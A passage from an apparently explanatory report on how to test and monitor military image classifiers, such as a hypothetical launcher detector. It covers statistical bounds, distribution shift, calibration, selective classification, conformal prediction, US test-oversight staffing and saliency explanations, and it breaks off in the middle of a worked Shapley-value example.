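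Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of trials per site and *ρ* is the correlation between the results of two trials at the same site. With 100 trials per site and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9. Dividing 3,000 by 10.9 leaves about 275 effective trials, which raises the bound from 0.1% to about 1.1%.

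Taking more pictures at the same 30 sites barely helps, because even with a million per site, the effective number of pictures never exceeds 30/0.1 = 300. Testers should spend the money on travel to more sites instead. If they take ten pictures at each of 300 sites, they still have 3,000 pictures, but the design effect drops to 1.9 and the bound to about 0.2%.

The result is rough because statisticians devised the design effect for the spread of averages, not for tests without failures. A different standard model, in which the sites' error rates follow a beta distribution, gives a bound of about 0.4% with the same correlation. Neither model supports the original 0.1%. Testers also cannot tell from a run without failures whether failures cluster by site, so they have to take the correlation from earlier trials that did produce failures, or assume a cautious value and say so.

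### When the field differs from the test

The calculations so far assume that the mix of pictures in the field will match the mix in the test. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags 1% of other vehicles on dry ground and 11% on wet ground. In a test with nine dry pictures for every wet one, its average error rate on those vehicles is 2%. In a country with nine wet roads for every dry one, the same classifier wrongly flags 10% of them. Among the 10,000 vehicles, that makes 990 wrong flags, and only about one flag in twelve is right.

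If the testers recorded their results separately for wet and dry ground, they can correct the estimate by reweighting those results to match conditions in the field, which is a good reason never to report the average alone. They cannot do this for snow if nobody tested the system on snow. Reweighting also does not help if the enemy starts hiding launchers inside container lorries, because a picture of a lorry that used to be correctly classified as harmless may now show a hidden launcher.

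Enemies also look for errors on purpose, whereas test statistics assume that wrong flags occur by chance at a stable rate. Suppose an enemy discovers that the classifier flags a drainpipe on a flatbed lorry nine times in ten, and puts 500 such lorries on the road. The classifier makes another 450 wrong flags, and its precision falls from 31% to 12%. The tests may have included only one such lorry or none, so a low average error rate is very weak evidence of how the classifier will handle the worst input that a determined person can find.

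Red-teaming, in which testers hire people to play the enemy, measures how much effort an attack takes. It is useful to know, for example, that a team found a working decoy in an afternoon, but nobody can convert that into a failure rate for a future battle.

### Forecasting accuracy without labels

A unit that arrives in a new country can photograph a thousand vehicles in a morning, but confirming what each one was takes much longer. Being able to estimate the classifier's accuracy from the photographs alone would therefore help a great deal.

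*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares ten methods for making such estimates. It uses 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets that differ from the models' training data, for example through artificial damage, a new camera position or a change of background. All the datasets are civilian, and all but two consist of images.

One method uses the model's own confidence scores. Suppose a classifier is right on 90% of familiar pictures. The tester finds the confidence level that 90% of those pictures exceed. If only 70% of the new pictures exceed it, the tester predicts 70% accuracy on them. Another method measures how often separately trained models give the same label, on the theory that they disagree more where they are less accurate.

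For each dataset, Yu and colleagues ranked the models by forecast and by true accuracy, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. They counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

| Dataset | What changed | Effective methods, of 10 | Correlation, confidence method | Correlation, agreement method |
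|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Artificial damage to small photographs | 9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| FMoW | Satellite pictures from other years and regions | 4 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| iWildCam | Wildlife cameras in new places | 0 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds shown against land | 1 | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| CheXpert | Chest X-rays of a group that models handle badly | 1 | 0.05 | −0.53 |

Artificial damage was the easiest kind of change to handle, and earlier studies had mostly used it. At least half of the methods were effective on only 8 of the 29 datasets. The satellite result is encouraging for military use because the task is fairly similar to reconnaissance, but a tester would have had to pick the right method in advance, and four of the other methods scored below 0.3 on the same pictures.

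The bird dataset is the closest match to the classifier that learned sand instead of launch tubes. In its training pictures, the background is a misleading clue to the kind of bird. Yu and colleagues suggest that models become overconfident in such cases. In a similar dataset of faces, models confidently label blond men as not blond because they have learned to associate blond hair with women. When the researchers split another dataset into groups without a misleading clue, the forecasts worked again. The launcher classifier may likewise be confident but wrong in wet fields, which would make its failures there harder to forecast.

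Even a correlation of 1 between forecast and true accuracy would not give a commander a failure rate. If three models have forecast accuracies of 95%, 90% and 85% and true accuracies of 60%, 50% and 40%, the forecasts rank the models perfectly, but each is at least 35 percentage points too high. The benchmark also ranks many models on one dataset, whereas a commander usually has one model and wants to know how it will perform in several places. These methods are good enough to help choose between classifiers or suggest where to send a labelling team first, but not to replace the labels.

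### Looking for guarantees

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the Pentagon, hopes that mathematics can do better. Its call for proposals, *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), states that methods for guaranteeing what AI systems can and cannot do "do not currently exist". The programme is mainly about generative AI, such as language models, though the call also lists a vision model for testing. The programme page, DARPA's *AIQ*, compares present evaluation to giving a person a quiz, and notes that there is no reason to expect the same answers after even a simple rewording.

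The programme has three levels of ambition. At the first, researchers predict results on specific problems from results on others, aiming to come within 5% of the test value. At the second, they predict performance on whole classes of problem. At the third, they work out which model design will suit a given class. The call sets out two 18-month phases, with 15 January 2025 as the start date for budgeting, so the second phase would run until early 2028.

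One group of teams develops the theory and another tests it. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract for testing. According to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025), its software will compare the theories' predictions with the behaviour of full-scale models, including on deliberately hard and unfamiliar problems.

Early results suggest that predictions need to become much more accurate. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a study with funding from the programme, predicted language models' scores on tasks those models had not attempted. The researchers compared each model's answers with other models' answers to similar questions, placed models with similar answers close together on a kind of map, and predicted a model's score from its position. Combined with an existing method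 that fills gaps in a table of scores, this gave an average error of about 0.10 on a suite of mathematics, translation, medical and legal tasks and about 0.07 on a second suite, or ten and seven percentage points for tasks scored by accuracy. With records from only ten models, each covering a fifth of the tasks, the errors rose to 0.17 and 0.11.

The study shows that outside information can greatly reduce the testing needed. When a model had answered eight questions from a task in the second suite, the combined method predicted its score on the full task with an average error of 0.05, against 0.08 for using the score on those eight questions alone. The study was not DARPA's official evaluation, so it does not show whether the programme has met its 5% target.

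A true guarantee would hold for every input that meets its assumptions. One tool on DARPA's list is Lipschitz continuity, a limit on how much a function's output can change when its input changes by a given amount. With a tight enough limit, an engineer could prove that no slight alteration of a particular tanker picture would change its label to "launcher". That proof would be useful against an enemy who alters a few pixels, but it would not cover a picture of a drainpipe on a flatbed lorry, which is not a slight alteration of any picture in the test set.

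### Limiting use to what the tests support

Neither forecasts nor proofs yet extend far beyond the tests, so the army has to use the classifier only where its tests apply. An assurance case explains in writing why that should be good enough. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a proposal written partly in the Pentagon's AI office, defines an assurance case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a claim about the system is true. The top claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks "while operating within its defined scope".

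For the launcher classifier, one supporting claim might be that on dry ground in daylight it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 1,000 other vehicles as launchers. The evidence would include the trial results, the list of sites, the assumed correlation and a record of how people established what each vehicle was. The argument would consist of reasons to think those sites resemble the roads the army will fly over. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for example by pointing out that all 30 sites lie in one province, which is much easier than challenging a general assurance that testing went well.

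The weakness is that the people who write the case usually want the system approved, and a long document can make thin evidence look convincing. Kapusta and colleagues leave the choice of risk assessment methods to the developer, and acknowledge that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. A reviewer should therefore ask for the failures first, and for the conditions the developer left out of scope.

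The case also goes out of date. Kapusta and colleagues want new checks at intervals and after significant events, because sensors wear out, surroundings change and engineers retrain models. The American directive calls for engineers to be able to reprogram a weapon quickly, but strictly speaking each new version starts again with no failure-free trials. Testers can rerun the old pictures in an afternoon, but once engineers have used those pictures to fix the model, a good score on them is much weaker evidence.

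The Pentagon's older measure of maturity, technology readiness levels, captures little of this. The levels run from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (a system proven in real operations). Browne and Bailey (2025) point out in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that an AI model can reach level 7 (a prototype in an operational environment) and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. They propose five additional gates: alignment with commanders' intentions, justified confidence, governance, data readiness and human readiness.

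Browne and Bailey's "justified confidence" gate is the one that needs statistics. It calls for evidence from varied and hostile conditions, then a decision on whether the error rate is tolerable for the task. A 5% error rate might be acceptable for advice but not for a weapon. They don't set the numbers, and probably no general framework could. But without a maximum error rate, a required number of independent sites and a named person who can refuse, an official can pass the gate by declaring confidence.

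### Who checks the tests in the United States

DOT&E supervises operational tests that the armed services mostly run themselves, so its staff are an independent check on whether the tests were realistic and the conclusions sound. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to drop functions that the law did not require. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year.

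*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, finds that the reorganization streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had more programmes than before, some in fields they did not know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The rows of GAO's staffing table add up to 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure of 126 posts, 106 of them filled, and the same low of 30.

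The number of programmes under oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged programmes and partly because the office decided that others no longer needed its attention. Fast-track programmes are a particular concern because new software is likely to arrive that way. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the oversight list included just 15 of them in February 2026, even though the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its work on them.

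The needs that DOT&E lists in *Test and Evaluation Resources* largely correspond to the problems above. The office asks for people with the software and data skills to quantify the performance and risk of AI systems, enough movable replicas of enemy vehicles with realistic camouflage and decoys, and credible simulated ranges for autonomous systems. Without the replicas, a test of the launcher classifier would measure only how well it recognizes undisguised launchers.

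Outsiders can also see much less of the test results than before. The office removed all its public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). A separate Pentagon office for the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

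### What field records can add

Real operations should supply the evidence that tests lack. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reports that all US combatant commands now use the Maven Smart System, a command-and-control system with AI, and that it helped the military strike thousands of targets in quick succession early in the war with Iran. These facts show how widely the system is used and how fast it works, but not how often it makes errors.

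To estimate a system's failure rate, someone has to establish afterwards what each target really was. A strike may destroy the evidence, and the people who assess the wreck may already know how the software labeled the target. The assessors should therefore work without seeing the label, and they should examine flags that operators rejected as well as those that led to attacks. If they examine only the attacks, they will measure the combined performance of the operators and the software but attribute it to the software alone.

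The rate of missed launchers is even harder to estimate. The classifier leaves 9,712 of the 10,000 vehicles unflagged, and 10 of those are launchers. If analysts checked a random 1,000 of the unflagged vehicles, they would expect to find about one launcher.

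## Detecting likely errors while the system is in use

Tests can show that about 31% of the launcher classifier's flags will be right on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher. But an operator with 288 flags on the screen still does not know which 90 are launchers. A score next to each flag would help if it were higher for flags that are more likely to be right. Researchers have found several ways to compute such a score, but they have tested them mostly on civilian images, such as everyday photographs, satellite scenes and tissue samples.

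### Confidence from the last layer

The cheapest number is one that the classifier already computes when it converts its last layer's scores to figures between 0 and 1. For *m* labels with scores z₁ to zₘ, the general form of that conversion, called softmax, is:

pₖ = e^zₖ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₘ)

The highest of these figures is the *confidence score*. In the launcher classifier, scores of 5 for "launcher" and 1 for "other" give a confidence of about 0.98, and scores of 3 and 1 give about 0.88.

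Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 30 and 28 also give 0.88. Because the figures have to add up to 1, none of the total is left for the possibility that a picture is unlike anything in the training data.

### Calibration

A confidence score is *calibrated* if outputs with a confidence of 80% are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. To check this, engineers sort outputs into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of its outputs that are right. The average gap between the two, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin, is the *expected calibration error*.

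Deep networks tend to be overconfident. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a network to sort small photographs into ten categories such as cat, dog and car. On 1,000 pictures kept out of training, its average confidence was 98.1%, but only 92.4% of its labels were right.

The usual fix is temperature scaling, in which engineers divide all the scores by a constant before applying the softmax formula. They pick the constant that best fits a set of labelled pictures. Dividing by 2, for example, turns scores of 5 and 1 into 2.5 and 0.5, which lowers the confidence from 0.98 to 0.88. When there are only two labels, temperature scaling never changes how the flags rank by confidence, so an operator who has time to check only the fifty most doubtful flags will check the same fifty as before.

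Rabanser and Papernot (2025) prove in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that rescaling confidence scores without changing their order cannot improve the choice of which outputs to trust. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two labels. In their tests on three networks, it improved calibration every time but hardly improved the separation of right labels from wrong ones. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks worked better because it does change the order.

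If the launcher classifier gave each of its 288 flags a confidence of 31%, it would be perfectly calibrated on this road, but the scores would not help the operator choose which flags to check.

Like precision, calibration depends on how common launchers are. Suppose engineers calibrated the classifier on a road where one vehicle in five was a launcher, so that flags with 80% confidence were right 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1. On a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher, the odds that any given vehicle is a launcher are about 25 times lower. The odds that the same flag is right fall by the same factor, to about 0.16 to 1, so it is right only about 14% of the time.

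### Passing on some flags and holding back others

In *selective classification*, the program passes on an output only if its confidence reaches a threshold, and leaves the rest to a person. *Coverage* is the share of outputs that it passes on, and *selective risk* is the share of those that are wrong. Plotting the risk against the coverage for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. These are five points on the curve for Gogulapati's network, which mislabelled 708 of 10,000 test pictures:

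| Coverage | Wrong labels passed on | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 | 0.16% |
| 70% | 43 | 0.61% |
| 80% | 98 | 1.23% |
| 90% | 283 | 3.14% |
| 100% | 708 | 7.08% |

The half of the pictures on which the model was most confident contained only 8 of its 708 errors, so confidence alone can separate errors from correct answers very well when the pictures resemble the training data.

Suppose a threshold on the launcher classifier keeps 80 of the 90 right flags and 60 of the 198 wrong ones. The operator sees 140 boxes instead of 288, and precision rises from 31% to 57%. The other 148 flags, including 10 launchers, go into a review queue. Even a perfect score would reach only 64% precision with 140 boxes, because only 90 flags are right. For higher precision, the operator would have to accept fewer boxes.

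The threshold does not catch the 10 launchers that the classifier never flagged. To find them, the program would also have to queue the least confident of its 9,712 "other" labels.

### The same threshold in new terrain

Suppose the unit moves to wet farmland, where the classifier again makes 90 right and 198 wrong flags but gives many of the wrong ones higher confidence scores than before. The same threshold now keeps 80 right flags and 140 wrong ones, so precision is 36%, only slightly better than the 31% with no threshold.

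The operator now sees 220 boxes, which look just like the old ones and all have a confidence above the threshold. The review queue has shrunk from 148 flags to 68, which looks like good news. Nearly two in three boxes are wrong, but nothing on the screen shows this. As far as the operator can tell, the extra boxes could mean there are more launchers.

These figures are invented, but experiments show the same pattern. Rabanser and Papernot tested selective classifiers on artificially damaged photographs and on images of tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. As the test images differed more from the training images, the accuracy of the accepted outputs fell further below what a perfect ordering would have achieved.

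*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026), the closest civilian match to military reconnaissance, tested 16 networks on satellite and aerial pictures under simulated cloud and other disturbances. On two of the datasets, networks trained beforehand on overhead pictures had a calibration error of about 0.02 in clear conditions and 0.44 under fairly heavy cloud, meaning that their stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by 44 percentage points on average. Networks trained beforehand on everyday photographs had an error of 0.25 under the same cloud. This is a problem for an army, which would naturally buy the specialized network.

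Under the heaviest cloud, the confidence threshold still accepted nearly every picture, though only 15% of the labels were right. Neither temperature scaling nor averaging several networks fixed this. Another technique roughly halved the calibration error under severe cloud but tripled it in clear weather. A buyer may have trouble asking about calibration, since Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers that present such networks and found no calibration figures.

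*ShadowTransfer* (2026), a benchmark for programs that find shadows in overhead images, gives more reason for hope. It recommends that users in a new city accept a fixed share of outputs instead of rescaling the confidence scores. For the launcher classifier, this would mean showing the 140 most confident flags in the new terrain instead of all 220 above the old threshold. The method needs no labelled images. It works if the move to new terrain has raised the scores but left their order mostly intact, but no threshold will help if the order has been scrambled, as seems to happen under severe cloud.

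In the shadow tests, performance worsened mainly on the shadows, while the error measure for the background rose by only 0.006 on average. An army that averaged its results over all vehicles could therefore miss a sharp decline on launchers, which make up 1% of the traffic.

### Why a confident error gets through

Part of the trouble is that the confidence score uses little of the network's information. The second-to-last layer describes each picture with a list of numbers, called features. The main network that Shin and Kim (2026) tested in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* has 768 features, so each picture is a point in a 768-dimensional space. From any point, the confidence changes fastest in one direction, and small steps in the 767 directions perpendicular to it barely change the confidence. Shin and Kim call this a blind spot because a picture can be odd in any of those directions without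 lowering the confidence.

The launcher classifier has two labels, and its confidence depends only on the difference between their scores, which is a single weighted sum of the features. A clear side view of a launcher and a strange view of a tanker under netting get the same confidence, say 0.98, if their sums match, however much their features differ otherwise. Those ignored differences are a place to look for more information about errors, but most of them may be irrelevant, and experiments have to determine whether any are useful.

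The method that Shin and Kim propose, CANARY, requires no retraining:

1. Engineers take the training pictures that the network labelled correctly and find the 512 directions in which their features vary most. They remove these directions, because they mostly repeat what the confidence score already contains. What remains of each picture's features is its *residual*.
2. They store the residuals separately for each label.
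3. When the network labels a new picture, the program measures the distance from its residual to the hundredth-nearest stored residual for that label.
4. The program turns the distance into a rank between 0 and 1. A rank of 0.01 means that only 1% of correctly labelled pictures in a reference set lay further out. It ranks the confidence in the same way.
5. It combines the two ranks into a single score, *S* = *w* ln(confidence rank) + (1 − *w*) ln(residual rank), and holds back the pictures with the lowest scores.

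Engineers tune the weight *w* on familiar pictures, and it was between 0.70 and 0.95 in the main tests. If *w* is 0.8 and the netted tanker has a confidence rank of 0.6 and a residual rank of 0.01, its score is about −1.33, the same as for a picture with both ranks at 0.26. The low residual rank moves the tanker well down the order, although its confidence was unremarkable.

Shin and Kim tested five networks under 77 conditions each, for 385 combinations in all. Seventy-five conditions were artificial damage such as noise and blur, and the other two were sets of unusual real pictures. CANARY matched or beat plain confidence in 382 of the 385 combinations, measured by the risk-coverage curve after correcting for each network's accuracy.

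These improvements are small but remarkably consistent. Their size is easier to grasp with a second measure, AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Confidence alone | CANARY | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.8537 | 0.8545 | 0.0008 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.8389 | 0.8401 | 0.0012 |
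| ConvNeXt-B | 0.8531 | 0.8576 | 0.0045 |
| Swin-B | 0.8298 | 0.8377 | 0.0079 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.8318 | 0.8406 | 0.0088 |

For every 1,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, CANARY orders one to nine more correctly. Its largest gain in the main tests was 0.028, for EfficientNet-B4 on drawings and other renditions of everyday objects. On natural photographs that are especially hard for classifiers, the score for ViT-B/16 rose from 0.684 to 0.687, which is still poor.

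CANARY adds about 50 microseconds per picture and almost never makes results worse, so there is little reason not to use something like it. But it will still miss most confident errors. Shin and Kim acknowledge that the method cannot catch a picture that looks typical of the wrong label, and they leave deliberate attacks to future work. A good decoy is designed to look typical of the wrong label. If the drainpipe on a flatbed lorry has the features of an ordinary launcher, its residual will be ordinary too.

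Adding a distance can also make error detection worse. When Gogulapati combined a simpler distance, from a picture's features to the average for its label, with two confidence measures, AUROC fell from 0.924 to 0.881. Among the 5,000 most trusted pictures, errors rose from 8 to 34. This is a single training run on undamaged photographs, but it fits Shin and Kim's finding that most of what such distances measure is already in the confidence score. The rest can be noise, which does the most harm among the flags an operator is least likely to question.

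### Strange pictures and wrong labels

Many engineers try to catch errors by looking for unfamiliar inputs. A typical detector measures how far a picture's features lie from those of the training pictures and raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a set threshold. But it can miss errors on ordinary pictures and raise alarms on strange ones that the system labels correctly.

| | Right label | Wrong label |
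|---|---|---|
| **Familiar picture** | A launcher on a desert road, labelled "launcher" | A tanker on a desert road, labelled "launcher" |
| **Strange picture** | A launcher in snow, labelled "launcher" | A new type of bridging vehicle, labelled "launcher" |

An alarm for unusual images would flag both vehicles in the bottom row, including a launcher that the classifier had recognized, but not the desert tanker.

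*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two scores with separate thresholds. The program first checks whether a picture is familiar enough, then whether the confidence in its label is high enough, and accepts the label only if the picture passes both checks. In the paper's tests, two scores gave more reliable results than one. The benefit was considerable when the strange inputs were very different from the training pictures, as handwritten digits are from photographs, but slight when they were similar. For an army, the benefit would probably be slight when the strange input is a new type of lorry on an ordinary road, because such a picture is likely to be similar to the training pictures.

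They also count every accepted strange input as a failure. This makes sense in their tests, where the strange inputs fit none of the classifier's labels, but it would be too strict for the launcher in snow, which one of the labels does fit.

No single detector works best everywhere. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, compared many scores on two main types of network. Simple scores based on the output probabilities were best at catching wrong labels on both. The best score for catching strange inputs depended on the type of network and on how far the inputs were from the training data. Shin and Kim used a standard distance measure, designed to find strange inputs, to separate right labels from wrong ones under changed conditions. It scored 0.81 on one network and 0.42 on another,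 which is worse than chance. An army therefore has to test a detector on its own network, even if the detector has worked well on others.

The two alarms also require responses from different people. If the classifier flags one vehicle with low confidence, an analyst can look more closely at it. If half the morning's pictures are strange, the commander has to decide whether to use the classifier there at all.

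### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces the single label with a set of labels and guarantees how often the set will contain the true one. Suppose an army wants that to happen 90% of the time. Engineers take 99 pictures with known labels and record, for each, 1 minus the softmax figure that the classifier gave to the true label. They sort the 99 values from lowest to highest and take the ninetieth, say 0.7. For a new picture, the program includes every label whose value is at most 0.7, meaning a softmax figure of at least 0.3.

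A vehicle scored 0.85 for "launcher" and 0.15 for "other" gets the set {launcher}. A vehicle scored 0.6 and 0.4 gets both labels, so the operator sees "launcher or other: check".

The guarantee holds because, if the new picture comes from the same source as the 99, its value is equally likely to land in any of 100 positions among theirs, and so has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90. In general, with *n* labelled pictures and an allowed error rate *α*, engineers use the value at position (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the cutoff, and the set contains the true label with probability at least 1 − *α*. This is true for any classifier, but a bad one will produce many sets with both labels.

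The argument assumes *exchangeability*, meaning that shuffling the new picture in with the old ones would make no statistical difference. If the 99 old pictures show desert and the new one shows wet fields, this assumption is false and the guarantee no longer holds. The enemy can also deliberately violate the assumption.

Even when the assumption holds, the 90% is an average over all vehicles. On this road, sets that always contained only "other" would easily reach 90% yet miss every launcher. Engineers can calibrate separately for each true label, but they need enough pictures of real launchers to do so.

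Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, address a similar unevenness. They collect a few hundred labelled cases from the new setting and use some to train a second model, the audit model, which predicts when the original model will be wrong. They use its predictions to adjust the prediction sets, then calibrate the adjusted sets on the remaining cases.

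One test was a tumour-detection task in which 10% of the pictures came from a different hospital. With 500 labelled pictures, the ordinary sets contained the true answer 90% of the time overall, as the guarantee requires, but only 20% of the time for the pictures that the original model handled worst. Three audited versions raised the 20% figure to between 71% and 84%.

Much of that improvement comes from listing both possible answers instead of choosing one. The task has only two answers, and the version that reached 84% gave an average of 1.82 for the worst pictures, so it must have listed both in at least four cases out of five. An operator would far rather see "launcher or other" than a confident mistake, but someone still has to identify the vehicle. Across all pictures, the audited sets averaged only 1.04 to 1.09 answers. Retraining the original model on the same data covered 89% of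 the worst cases but gave 1.25 answers on average, so it sent many more easy pictures for review.

Obtaining the labels is the main obstacle in war. A unit would have to confirm what several hundred local vehicles were, and 500 vehicles on this road would include only about five launchers.

### Certifying a threshold

Labelled pictures can also support a guarantee for a plain confidence threshold. In Gogulapati's procedure, engineers fix a list of candidate thresholds in advance. For each one, they count how many labelled pictures it would accept and how many of those the system gets wrong, and calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. They choose the threshold that accepts the most pictures while keeping the bound under a target.

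With a 5% target and 1,000 labelled pictures, the chosen threshold accepted 845 of them with 15 errors, which gave an upper bound of 4.04% on the error rate. On 10,000 new pictures, it accepted 84.8%, and 2.06% of those were wrong. With only 250 labelled pictures, the bounds were looser, so the procedure chose a stricter threshold that accepted 70.8%. The two scores that included a feature distance could not meet the 5% target with 250 labelled pictures.

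The bounds are conservative because they must hold for 315 candidate rules at once. If a rule makes no errors on *n* accepted pictures, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 3/*n* when it is the only rule tested, but about 8.7/*n* when all 315 are tested together. A rule with no errors therefore needs about 170 accepted pictures to certify an error rate of at most 5%.

Despite the name *ShiftGuard*, the study includes no distribution shift, and Gogulapati warns readers not to infer any protection against it. A certificate obtained in the desert therefore gives no guarantee in the wet fields. However, the procedure is easy to repeat, and a unit that can label 250 local pictures could at least find out whether it can certify any useful threshold there.

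### Where to put the threshold, and who checks the rest

In principle, the threshold for review can be set by weighing the harm of a wrong flag against the effort of a review. Suppose letting a wrong flag through without review is *c* times as bad as spending an analyst's time on a review. If the flag is right with probability *p*, the expected loss from skipping the review is (1 − *p*)*c*, measured in reviews, so a review is worthwhile whenever *p* is below 1 − 1/*c*. If *c* is 50, the threshold is 0.98. This calculation requires probabilities calibrated for the place where the unit is fighting, and an estimate of how much worse it is to attack a tanker wrongly than to use an analyst's time. An army will probably have neither and will instead choose the threshold by how many flags its analysts can review. It should then measure the resulting precision.

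A flag above the threshold still needs verification. In the original terrain, 60 of the 140 accepted flags are wrong, and the duty to verify targets applies to all 140. Accepting a flag should only mean that the operator looks at it first. In a munition that attacks without review, the threshold determines whether the munition dives, so the commander may reasonably choose a very high threshold and accept that some launchers will escape.

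Someone has to review the 148 flags in the queue. If the unit discards them, it finds 80 of the 100 launchers instead of 90. If an analyst spends two minutes on each, the review takes almost five hours, and by then the launchers may have driven away. The work is also tedious, because only about one flag in fifteen is a launcher. The reviewer should have something the classifier lacked, such as a second camera angle, a radar track or a radio intercept, because otherwise they are largely guessing from the same blurred picture.

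In fog, the program might hold back 250 of the 288 flags. It is safer to review as many of these as time allows than to lower the threshold, which would clear the queue by moving doubtful flags onto the operator's main screen. The remaining flags should be marked "unreviewed", so that nobody takes them for cleared vehicles. The unit should decide in advance what share of rejected flags will make it stop using the classifier in that area, because it will be hard to agree on a limit during an operation.

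That rule would not have helped in the wet fields, where the queue got shorter. To catch this failure, the unit has to check accepted flags too. If it finds out what 50 randomly chosen accepted flags really were, about 29 should be launchers at 57% precision and about 18 at 36%. A cut-off between those counts would identify the right precision level more than nine times in ten.

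## Explaining an image classifier's decision

A unit that checks 50 accepted flags and finds too many errors still does not know what in the pictures caused them. Explanation methods are meant to identify the cause, and most produce a *saliency map*, which marks the parts of a picture that supposedly influenced the output most. An operator may trust a flag if the map marks the launch tube and doubt it if the map marks the sand. Both reactions assume that the map shows what the network used and that wrong flags have different maps from right ones, but neither assumption has held reliably when researchers tested it.

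### Gradients and Grad-CAM

The simplest map uses gradients. Let *s* be the network's score for "launcher" before the softmax step, and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel *i*. For every pixel, the program computes |∂s/∂xᵢ|, which is how fast the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. It then colours the pixels with the largest values.

This measures sensitivity, which can differ from contribution. Suppose the score rises as more of the launch tube comes into view but levels off once half of it is visible. In a clear picture of the whole tube, small changes to the tube hardly affect the score, so the map leaves it dark, although the tube produced the flag. The map can also highlight areas that contributed little, as in an example from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017), where the gradient map for a picture of a volcano gave large values to plain sky.

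Grad-CAM uses the last convolutional layer of the network instead of the pixels. That layer turns the picture into a stack of coarse grids, each of which responds to a different pattern. If Aₖ is grid *k*, the program computes:

αₖ = average of ∂s/∂Aₖ over all cells of the grid

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ)

Suppose there are two grids, with weights α of 0.5 and −0.2. A cell on the launch tube has the values 3 and 1, so its brightness is 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.3. A cell on bare sand has the values 0 and 4, which gives −0.8, and the program sets this to zero. It then stretches the resulting map over the picture. If a 10-by-10 grid covers a picture 320 pixels wide, each cell is 32 pixels wide. A lorry 40 pixels long spans only two or three cells, so the map can barely separate its tube from its cab.

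### Hiding parts of the picture

Other methods need no access to the network's internals. They hide parts of the picture, run the network again and record the new score.

LIME divides the picture into patches and hides random selections of them, often a thousand times. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to versions close to the original:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if patch *i* is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and φᵢ is the patch's contribution. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that many methods share this formula and differ only in how they calculate the contributions.

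Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about dividing a joint payoff among players. If v(S) is the output when only the parts in the set S are visible, the contribution of part *i* among *n* parts is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out part *i*. In words, the program reveals the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much the output rises when part *i* appears.

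In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues tested a network on MSTAR, a public set of 1990s radar images of ten military vehicles. They blacked out the vehicle, its radar shadow, the background or any two of these, and measured how often the network still named the right vehicle.

| Visible parts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and background | 98% |
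| Vehicle and background | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and background | 27% |
| Vehicle | 34% |
| Background | 23% |
| Shadow | 16% |
| Nothing (assumed) | 10% |

The last figure is an assumption, because a fully black picture always gets the same label, which is right roughly one time in ten. The vehicle's contribution in the six possible orders is then:

- Vehicle first (two orders): 34 − 10 = 24 points
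- Vehicle after the shadow only: 33 − 16 = 17 points
- Vehicle after the background only: 65 − 23 = 42 points
- Vehicle last (two orders): 98 − 27 = 71 points

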